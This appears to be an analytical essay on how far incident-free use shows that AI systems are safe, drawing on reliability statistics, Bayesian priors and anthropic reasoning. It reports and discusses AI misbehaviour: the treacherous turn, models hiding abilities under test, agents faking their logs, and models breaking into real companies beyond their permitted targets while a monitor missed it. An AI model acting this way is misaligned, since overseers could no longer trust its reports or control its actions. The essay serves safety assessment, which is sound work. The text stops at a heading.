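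Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the question. Those measurements were decisive because they would have come out differently if the asteroid were on course for the Earth. A few years of AI use without reported harms would be decisive only if a dangerous system would have produced a different record by now, and the record on AI does not establish that.

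Collman, Rogero and William Brewer make a similar complaint about AI companies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They published it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed the documents in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set out how they would manage severe risks, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025.

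Collman and colleagues' central criticism is that none of the five adequately allows for false negatives, meaning tests that find nothing when something is there. For example, Google DeepMind describes its precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" before "pose", since the company can act only on the dangers it detects. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because someone may later bring out the ability with a better prompt or more training.

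Collman and colleagues contrast this with established industries, which assume that they have probably missed something important. Oil companies distinguish known risks, which they have documented, from unknown ones, and they investigate incidents and near misses to uncover the unknown ones. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish how likely their tests are to miss a danger, which is P(empty | dangerous) in the terms used here, and how much risk they are willing to accept. Without that probability, nobody outside the company can tell whether a clean test result corresponds to a ratio of 20 or 1.05.

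A company could answer that an imperfect test is still evidence, and that several different tests, each likely to catch a danger, can combine to give strong evidence. That is correct if the tests do not all miss the same things. A stronger reply is that the critics also need evidence for their own position. Collman and colleagues believe that extinction-level disasters are very likely if companies continue, but they also allow that the harm may stay limited for a few more years. A few years of limited harm would therefore be only weak evidence against their view, and no evidence for it. Their case has to rest on other reasons for expecting disaster, which sceptics are entitled to ask for.

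### Harms that surface late

Some harms take so long to appear that r is close to zero for years. ChatGPT has been open to the public for four years. If regular use caused an illness that took at least five years to develop, no record could yet contain a case, however many people had used ChatGPT.

In August 1995 Altman and Bland listed several questions on which people often cited a lack of evidence. One was whether BSE, or "mad cow disease", could pass from cattle to humans. Britain had then gone nearly nine years without an established human case since vets identified the disease in 1986. In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE, probably before 1989. The list also included the worry that antimony in cot mattresses was causing sudden infant deaths, for which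 a later British inquiry found no evidence. The lack of evidence in 1995 was not enough to show which of these dangers was real.

Even after a slow harm appears, it can be hard to see in any one place. Altman and Bland give the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a statistically significant effect, but when researchers pooled all 24, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Most of the trials were too small to show the benefit, so doctors were slow to recognise it. Similarly, harm from a chatbot might be visible only when figures from many schools or clinics are combined.

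Incident reports are unsuited to harms that are hard to trace to a product, because each report needs somebody to connect one person's trouble to one product. Altman and Bland recommend looking for evidence directly, for example with case-control studies. These compare people who have a condition with similar people who don't, and check whether the suspected cause was more common in the first group. A well-designed study that found no link would be much stronger evidence of safety than an empty database.

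The people least worried about an AI catastrophe have the most reason to care whether a lack of reports is evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, lost jobs, weaker social trust and the decline of the free press matter much more than runaway AI. These harms don't happen on a particular date or have a single party responsible, so a record without catastrophes is almost no evidence about them.

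### Systems that behave well while they are watched

A dangerous system might also cause no incidents because it has a reason to behave well. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known version of this idea. Suppose an AI system has aims that conflict with its developers' aims and is clever enough to understand its position. While it is weak, misbehaving would get it switched off or retrained, so its best strategy is to cooperate until it is too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom called the change of behaviour at that point a "treacherous turn". He imagined that by then people who warned about AI would have little credibility left, because their earlier warnings had not come true and each new generation of systems had seemed safer than the last.

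If an unsafe system is as likely as a safe one to have an empty incident record, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the empty record is not evidence of safety, however many people use the system.

A clean record can make it more probable that a system is dangerous but hiding it. Suppose someone starts with a 60% probability that a system is safe, 30% that it is openly dangerous and 10% that it is dangerous but hiding it. An openly dangerous system would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, while the other two kinds would be certain to have one. After a clean record, the probabilities become 84% safe, 2% openly dangerous and 14% dangerous but hiding it. The record is reassuring because the total probability of danger has fallen from 40% to 16%. But nearly all the remaining danger is hidden, and a longer clean record will not reduce it.

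Bostrom's argument is about a system far more capable than any that existed in 2014, but parts of it can now be tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. Collman and colleagues point out that researchers who found a worrying behaviour have sometimes also found the model trying to conceal it. They infer that people may have only a short time, or none, to detect a given ability before models learn to hide it.

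Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they see it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which people can't do with a human liar, and can use other AI systems to look for deception. A model that deceived its developers would still have to get past financial controls, security systems and human approval before it could do much damage.

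The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs and investigators still found out, so at least some concealment fails. A mediocre deceiver should leave a trail of failed attempts, and the treacherous turn requires a system that hides its aims almost perfectly from the time it first has them. But people know only about the attempts that failed. A model can also do harm without any plan to deceive if it confuses a test with reality, as when Anthropic's models broke into real companies that they took for part of an exercise.

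More months of ordinary use will not settle whether a system is deceptive. Researchers could learn more by examining the inside of the model, or by testing how it acts when it wrongly believes nobody is watching, because a system cannot shape these results by behaving well when it thinks it is watched. If those checks would probably catch a deceptive system, finding nothing is evidence that the system is not deceptive.

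### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

In the extreme case of human extinction, nobody would survive to file a report, so no record that anyone can consult could include it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of risk drawn from history. The paper is mainly about natural disasters, but it names AI among the man-made threats to human survival.

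Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Indonesia, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a given period is 50%, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Imagine 100 planets like this. Fifty have no eruption. Fifty do, and people survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with someone to look back, and only five of those, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took one in 11 as the chance of an eruption, they would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is:

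**PQ / (1 − P + PQ)**

The bias grows as Q, the chance that humanity survives the catastrophe, shrinks. When Q is zero, no observer ever finds such a catastrophe in their past, whatever the true risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to particle colliders, which physicists had argued could not destroy the Earth because natural cosmic rays have hit it with greater energy for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it. They prefer evidence that doesn't depend on the observer's own survival, such as counts of nearby stars and black holes.

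Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the bias does not exist. Suppose Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth cannot harm her. Jill learns that people on Earth have survived for a very long time. She would still be alive if they had died out, so she can treat their survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

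The problem with the factor of 5.5 is that the example fixed the chance of an eruption at 50% for all 100 planets. Someone who doesn't know the chance also has to consider planets where eruptions are rare, and a much larger share of those have survivors. Survival is therefore evidence of a low rate, while the bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe pushes the estimate up. In Thomas's model, which covers many generations, the two effects cancel out, and the frequency of past eruptions is a good estimate of their rate. Once Jack has counted the eruptions, the chance that none of them was fatal depends only on their number and deadliness, not on their underlying rate.

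Thomas compares the error to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. He compares the case where Q is zero to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row, from which an observer should conclude that heads is very unlikely.

The rebuttal depends on Thomas's assumption that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence conflict with this assumption, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. His argument is still the stronger one. Ćirković and colleagues show that survivors could not have seen a different history, but the strength of evidence depends on how probable it is under each hypothesis, and survival is less probable when the risk is high.

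Survival over a long period can be very strong evidence of safety. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), who used the 200,000 years that humans have existed to estimate the natural risk of extinction. If that risk were 7 in 100,000 a year, the expected number of extinctions would be 14, and the chance of surviving would be e<sup>−14</sup>, or less than one in a million. Humanity's survival is therefore about a million times more likely if the annual risk is tiny than if it is 7 in 100,000.

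General-purpose AI has a much shorter history. Surviving four years is about 15 times more likely if the annual chance of extinction from AI is 1% than if it is 50%, so a 50% risk now looks implausible. But survival is only 1.18 times more likely at 1% than at 5%, so those four years are little evidence against a 5% annual risk, which almost everyone would consider intolerable.

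## How much safety can incident-free use demonstrate?

The survival calculation compares two chosen levels of risk. Doctors and engineers more often ask how high the rate of accidents could be, given that none has happened so far. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised a simple answer in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

### The rule of three

Suppose that every run of a system has the same probability p of causing an incident, and that the runs are independent of one another. One run goes well with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5%:

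**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the *rule of three*. If p were higher than 3/n, a run of n clean results would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors gave a new dye to 167 patients and none reacted. The upper bound on the new dye's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, so it could still be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. It would take 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the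 new dye was no worse.

Surgeons have made the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series. They called it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare keyhole surgery the method of choice on the basis of one such series.

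### When people miss some of the incidents

The rule assumes that somebody notices every incident. If people notice only a share d of them, the chance that a run adds an incident to the record is p × d. Public health officials take the same step when they check whether a disease has gone. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm infection, the expected number of true positive tests is the number of people tested, times the prevalence, times the chance that the test detects an infected person. Putting p × d in place of p gives:

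**p ≈ 3/(n × d)**

If people report only some of the incidents they notice, d has to include the reporting probability too.

Suppose a billion people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and no report arrives of some particular harm.

| Share of incidents that people notice and report | Upper bound per conversation | Average number of incidents per week at that bound |
|---|---|---|
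| 100% | 3 in 10 billion | 3 |
| 1% | 3 in 100 million | 300 |
| 0.01% | 3 in a million | 30,000 |

The last column is always 3/d, however many conversations there were. More use lowers the bound on the rate per conversation, but not the number of incidents that could have gone unrecorded. This matters most for catastrophes. Nobody would miss one, so d is 1, and four years without any are compatible with an average of up to three every four years, whether people had a million conversations in that time or a trillion. A larger number of past conversations therefore does not lower the bound on how many catastrophes to expect in the next four years at the same level of use.

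The formula also requires each incident to have an independent chance of being discovered. If there is a 95% chance that nobody is looking for incidents, no amount of use without a recorded incident can establish a 95% bound.

### Rare users, rare tasks and new abilities

The bound applies to the average chance of harm across all conversations, and in most of them harm may have been impossible. Let f be the share of conversations in which the conditions for a harm are present, and q the chance of harm when they are. Then the average chance of harm is p = f × q, and a clean record of n conversations puts an upper bound of about 3/(n × f) on q.

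Suppose that in the week of ten billion conversations, one conversation in a billion involves a user who is both willing and able to turn instructions for a dangerous virus into an outbreak. The week then contains ten such conversations. If none leads to harm, the upper bound on q is 26%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) The bound of 3 in 10 billion for conversations in general is still correct, but only while the mix of users stays the same. If a hundred times as many such users started using the chatbot, the rate of harm would rise a hundredfold.

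An ability the model does not yet have is a harder case, because f is zero. No number of conversations in which people asked an older model for help with a virus can show what happens when a model is able to give that help.

Testing before release has the same problem, with a much smaller sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a dangerous model would comply with one request in 1,000 and an acceptable one with one in 2,000. A clean result on all 520 would be only 1.3 times as likely from the acceptable model as from the dangerous one. Even with 100,000 requests, this likelihood ratio would stay below 2 if the dangerous model complied less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 and the acceptable one half as often.

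Better sampling can help. Vets who want to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection cannot test every animal, so they calculate how likely they would be to find nothing if the infection were present at a chosen low level. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of these methods that vets can improve their chances of finding an infection by testing the animals most likely to have it. A developer can likewise raise f by concentrating on the users and tasks most likely to cause trouble, but must first know which those are.

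Another approach is to measure how close each request comes to producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude models on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A request that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small probability of getting a useful answer, and a few requests have much higher probabilities than the rest. They plotted how the highest probabilities grew as they added requests, then extended the line. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

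That is much more than a list of 900 refusals could provide. However, the forecasts of the single riskiest request were too low about a third of the time. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, but a determined attacker would look for different ones.

### How much depends on prior belief

The rule of three ignores everything except the record. A Bayesian calculation starts from what someone believed about the incident rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe that belief with a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve over all possible rates that two numbers, a and b, define. They behave like an imaginary earlier record of a incidents in b units of exposure, with an average rate of a/b. After a further t units with no incidents, the updated belief is:

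**Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(a, b + t), with an average rate of a/(b + t)**

The chance that another s units will also pass without an incident is:

**[(b + t)/(b + t + s)]<sup>a</sup>**

Suppose an AI agent has worked for 1,000 days without a serious incident, and three people with different prior beliefs look at its record.

| Prior belief | Average rate before | Average rate after | Chance of another 1,000 clean days |
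|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (a = 1, b = 0) | None (no finite average) | 1 in 1,000 days | 50% |
| As if 0.1 incidents in 100 days | 1 in 1,000 days | 1 in 11,000 days | 94% |
| As if 10 incidents in 10,000 days | 1 in 1,000 days | 1 in 1,100 days | 42% |

The person in the middle row thought that the agent was probably very safe but might be very unsafe, and after 1,000 days without an incident has nearly ruled out the second possibility. The person in the bottom row was already fairly sure of the rate and has hardly changed their estimate. These two people started with the same average and saw the same record, but their final estimates differ tenfold. The person in the top row gets an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 days, the same as the rule of three.

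Littlewood and Strigini use the formula to work out what an engineer would have to believe before testing a program to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that it had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer has to start out 46% confident that it would, so the test adds only four percentage points.

A strong prior belief can be reasonable. Winkler and colleagues assume that the new dye's risk is probably similar to the old one's, which lowers the upper bound on that risk from 1.8% to 0.11%. Radiologists' long experience with the old dye supports this assumption. It is much less clear whether anyone has comparable grounds for a belief about a new AI model.

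Assessors can limit the effect of a badly chosen prior by committing only to beliefs they can defend. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends this for driverless cars, because with few or no failures the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to the prior. For example, an assessor might commit only to an 80% chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

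Winkler and colleagues warn that being cautious at every step can backfire. A screening programme for rare metabolic disorders had tested about 13,000 healthy newborns without a false alarm when it flagged co-author Smith's daughter. The rule of three puts the false alarm rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that pessimistic figure puts her chance of having the disorder at under 2%. Their best estimate of the false alarm rate, which drew on expert opinion as well as the record, puts it at about 5%, so the pessimistic figure understated her risk. Similarly, if staff at an AI company assume a high false alarm rate for a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, they may dismiss its first real detection.

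### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's *rule of succession* is a popular shortcut that avoids choosing a prior. If something has not happened in n trials, the rule puts the probability that it will happen on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini give the corresponding probability of success for a software development method. If the method has succeeded on all n projects so far, the next project succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure on the eleventh project is still 1 in 12.

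The rule does contain a prior, in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For chatbots, this prior gives an even chance that more than half of all conversations end in catastrophe. Winkler and colleagues object to using such priors for events that have never happened, because hardly anyone who thought about it would hold that belief.

An optimist and a pessimist could both cite the rule accurately. If people have had a trillion conversations without a catastrophe, the rule gives a chance of about one in a trillion that the next conversation will cause one, but a 50% chance that at least one of the next trillion will.

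The rule is also inconsistent, because its answer for the same record depends on how catastrophes are grouped. After four years without a catastrophe, it gives a probability of one in six for the fifth year. Applying it separately to ten kinds of catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a financial collapse and a long blackout, gives each a probability of one in six, for an expected total of 1.7 catastrophes that year. Applying it once to "any of the ten" gives a probability of one in six that any of them will happen.

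### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before general-purpose AI. Regulators wanted critical airliner systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is less strict than it sounds, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

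*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

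Fixing faults as they appear improves software, but it is still difficult to demonstrate safety through use. When testers of a command-and-control system did this for 130 failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. According to data that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Across a million copies, each of those faults would cause an error about 200 times a year.

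*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the standard calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, crashes involving human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If driverless cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

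The time needed depends on the size of the fleet as well as the standard of safety. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. Chatbots can be used on an even larger scale. If a billion people each use them for an hour a week, they accumulate Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in ten weeks.

So a shortage of hours is not the main obstacle for AI. In a 2011 article on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible for some software, and that doubt had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging which outputs were correct. They also complained that people cited them for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had never proposed a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence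 available.

Strigini thinks Kalra and Paddock's result is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, and if neither the car nor the way people use it changes (message quoted by Jones, 2025, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The second condition is hard to satisfy. AI companies replace their models every few months. Even moving the same car to a different environment makes the relevance of its past driving unclear, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026).

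### Runs that share a cause

The rule of three also requires runs to be independent, and the break-ins at Anthropic show that this assumption can fail badly. All four incidents, which involved seven runs, came from Irregular's tests, which had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later built a simulated hacking test that had a similar misconfiguration and could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

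The probability p of a break-in varies across runs like these. It is close to zero in a properly sealed test, because the model cannot reach an outside company. In a misconfigured test, a break-in may be more likely than not. Estimating the risk therefore depends most on knowing how often tests are misconfigured, and a thousand more runs of the same sealed test would provide little evidence about that.

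Suppose a developer has 100,000 clean runs, spread evenly over 20 sets of tests from 20 different suppliers. Treating every run as independent gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 in 100,000 on the incident rate. But if a supplier's mistake would affect every run in its set, the developer has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of suppliers making that mistake is 14%.

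Many cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for groups of m observations with correlation ρ:

**effective n = n/[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

With 5,000 runs in each group, a correlation of 0.01 between runs within each group means the 100,000 runs provide only as much evidence as about 2,000 independent runs. The upper bound rises from 3 to about 150 in 100,000. Vets make a similar adjustment when infected animals are clustered on the same farms.

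Shared causes can also make safeguards fail together. If two monitors each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack once in a million. Software engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems on this principle by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. The log-reading monitor that Anthropic tested missed the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and reading that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

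### Adversaries choose when to act

Treating p as fixed is reasonable for a machine part that might break at any moment, but not for a criminal who has found a way past a model's safeguards and is saving it for a valuable target. While the criminal waits, n keeps growing without a recorded incident, so the upper bound on p keeps falling even though the danger has not changed.

Attackers can also repeat a request until it works. If a forbidden request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, most people who try it will give up first, but someone who automates 10,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. *SCARCE* (2026) describes the users of a deployed model as a large, mostly harmless population with a small adversarial group inside it. An average over all users will make the model look safer than it is against that group.

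Skilled attackers working for the developer can provide better evidence. Kaur imagines a team that would break through the safeguards of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of the model being acceptable. A fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean results to match this, if dangerous models complied with one request in 1,000 and acceptable models with one in 2,000. A team that breaks almost every model it tries is not much use, because its failure would be surprising for either kind of model. The percentages are illustrative, and a real team would have to establish its own by attacking models whose safety it already knew.

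### When a few incidents do most of the damage

All these bounds count incidents regardless of size. Even a record that contains failures can mislead if it doesn't distinguish between them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a driverless car should intervene. It can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when there is danger. They found that even a deliberately cautious calculation may be dangerously optimistic if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

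The problem is worse when the cost of incidents varies widely. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 AI incidents cost $10,000 and the other costs $1 billion, so the average is about $1 million. An insurer that has seen 100 incidents has a 90% chance of having seen no billion-dollar ones. It would then calculate an average of $10,000, a hundred times too low. The other 10% of the time, it would have seen at least one and would calculate an average of $10 million or more, which is roughly ten times too high or worse. Most insurers would therefore underestimate the expected loss.

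Statisticians say that a distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values are much more common than a bell curve would allow. A standard example is the power law, in which the share of incidents with losses above x is:

**P(loss > x) = (m/x)<sup>α</sup>**

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 3, the largest 1% of incidents account for about 5% of the total expected loss. If α is 1.1, they account for 66%, and the largest one in 10,000 account for 43%. A record of 100 incidents will usually contain none of these one-in-10,000 incidents. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit, so in practice it depends on how bad the worst possible event could be.

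The value of α for AI incidents is unknown, and their losses may not follow a power law at all. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that millions of people use the same model, so a single flaw could harm many of them at once. On the other hand, companies may be able to shut down a faulty model quickly, which would cap the damage. The small incidents on record cannot settle whether the tail is heavy, because most incidents would be small either way.

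### Harms that are common and visible

The rule of three still works well when a harm is frequent enough to have shown up by now, people would notice it, and conditions are stable. Kalra and Paddock stress that safety is harder to demonstrate for deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars do no worse. Google's test cars had covered only 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes. A comparison with human drivers could already suggest that the test cars had fewer crashes causing only property damage, but it could not support any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

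Kaur makes the same case for AI tests, against critics who dismiss them altogether. If a dangerous model would comply with one harmful request in 100 and an acceptable one with one in 200, the acceptable model is about 14 times as likely to comply with none of AdvBench's 520 requests. Even a single harmful answer would favour the acceptable model, which is about 7 times as likely to give exactly one, because a dangerous model would give about five on average. These likelihood ratios are evidence about real use only if the 520 requests resemble what real users ask and the model has not just learned to pass the test.

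A company can also use the formula to work out how much incident-free use it needs. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a coding agent deletes a customer's files by mistake in fewer than one task in 10,000, and it expects customers to notice and report half of such deletions. It would then need 60,000 tasks with no reported deletions. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need six million.

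## Does one model's record carry over to the next?

A company that needs 60,000 clean tasks to vouch for its coding agent can add them up only if the same agent does all of them. If it installs a new model halfway through, it has two records of 30,000 tasks each and needs a reason to combine them.

The rule of three and similar bounds assume that the chance of harm per use stays fixed. For driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes that assumption only for a "finalised" version in unchanging conditions. Thoroughly retraining a component counts as a change, as does moving to another country. Even an unchanged car can meet conditions that its record doesn't cover. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn against using a summer of driving to predict safety in winter.

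With general-purpose AI, at least five things change:

- **The weights.** Each new model has new ones, and developers also retrain models that are already on sale.
- **The safeguards.** The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's tests ran without the filters that ship with its public models. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it checked.
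- **The tools and autonomy.** A model that could only answer questions last year may now have a password and permission to work overnight.
- **The users.** People bring harder tasks to a model once they learn it can do them, and attackers change their requests when the old ones stop working.
- **The environment.** It includes other AI agents, and there are more of them every month.

### Choosing the reference class

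A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely something is to happen in the next case. Suppose a company has just released a version of its coding agent and wants to know how often it will delete a customer's files by mistake. The company could look at the records of this version, all its own models, or every AI agent on the market.

| Reference class | Tasks so far | Deletions | 95% upper bound per million tasks |
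|---|---|---|---|
| This version | 20,000 | 0 | 150 |
| All the company's models | 2 million | 4 | 4.6 |
| All general-purpose AI agents | 100 million | 3,000 | 31 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the highest bound is more than 30 times the lowest. The new version's own record is relevant but too short to show much. A company that is free to choose will be tempted to use the middle row, its own two million tasks, which gives a reassuring figure if the new version resembles the old ones. The industry's record is the longest, but it includes products built with more or less care.

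Separating a class by model version can change the answer again. If all four deletions came from the version just before this one, and that version had done only 100,000 tasks, its rate was 40 per million and the older models' clean record is irrelevant.

Assigning a probability to each possible class avoids having to choose one, but a small doubt can then dominate the result. Strigini (2025) describes a system that is 90% likely to have a one-in-10-million chance of a mishap per mission and 10% likely to have a one-in-100 chance. The overall chance is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. For a new AI model, the doubt is whether it behaves like its predecessors, and another million incident-free tasks from those predecessors would not reduce it.

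The estimated chance of failure falls quickly as the new model completes tasks without failing. A model that failed once in 100 tasks would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 without a failure. In Strigini's example, 500 clean tasks lower the overall estimate from one in 1,000 to about seven in a million, provided somebody would have noticed a failure.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* reaches a similar result for a driverless car that moves to a somewhat easier setting. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, an assessor's cautious confidence in the car is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The assessor's prior beliefs, including their confidence that the new setting is no worse, determine that limit.

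### Proven in use

Safety engineers have long accepted a restricted form of carry-over. Standards for industrial controls and for cars allow a "proven in use" argument, in which a component's service record counts towards its approval in a new product if neither the component nor its job has changed significantly. Engineers therefore avoid altering safety-critical parts if they can, because a change undermines the confidence they gained from expensive checks.

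A related argument uses a short record to justify a slightly longer period of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives airliners as an example. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by the time of the paper. No test programme could give enough confidence in advance for that many flights. But a regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six safe months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

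Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how much confidence it earns. Let P be the probability, before any use, that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. If it does have such a fault, let q be the chance of a mishap per use. After t uses without a mishap, the chance that the next s uses will also go well is:

**[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>t + s</sup>] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)<sup>t</sup>]**

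Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest result. That value is moderate, because a system that failed often would have failed already and one that fails very rarely will probably not fail soon. The result then depends only on P and the ratio of future use to past use.

With P at 92%, a clean record supports 95% confidence that five times as much future use will also be clean. After a clean year with a fixed number of self-driving trucks, a mine operator could be 95% confident about the next five years. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, it reaches the same amount of use sooner, so a clean first year supports that confidence for only about another year and a half.

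AI use has grown faster than that. If use doubles every six months, people will use AI five times as much in the next 15 months, approximately, as in all the time before. That period will not get longer, however many years pass without a recorded harm.

The method also shows how much of the final confidence was there at the start. To be 95% confident about as much future use as there has already been, an assessor must start with P at 82%. For a hundred times as much future use, P must start at 95%, so the record adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence.

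Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-driving metro train. For cars on public roads, it would work only early on and between software upgrades. One mishap ends the calculation, because it proves that the system has a fault. AI agents often have mishaps, so the method could apply to them only for catastrophes, and few people would start out 92% sure that a model could never cause one.

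If engineers can show convincingly that an upgrade did not make a system less safe, they can treat the old version's record as the new version's, and any error will be on the side of caution. For an AI model, most of the difficulty is in showing that the upgrade did not reduce safety.

### Experience with earlier models

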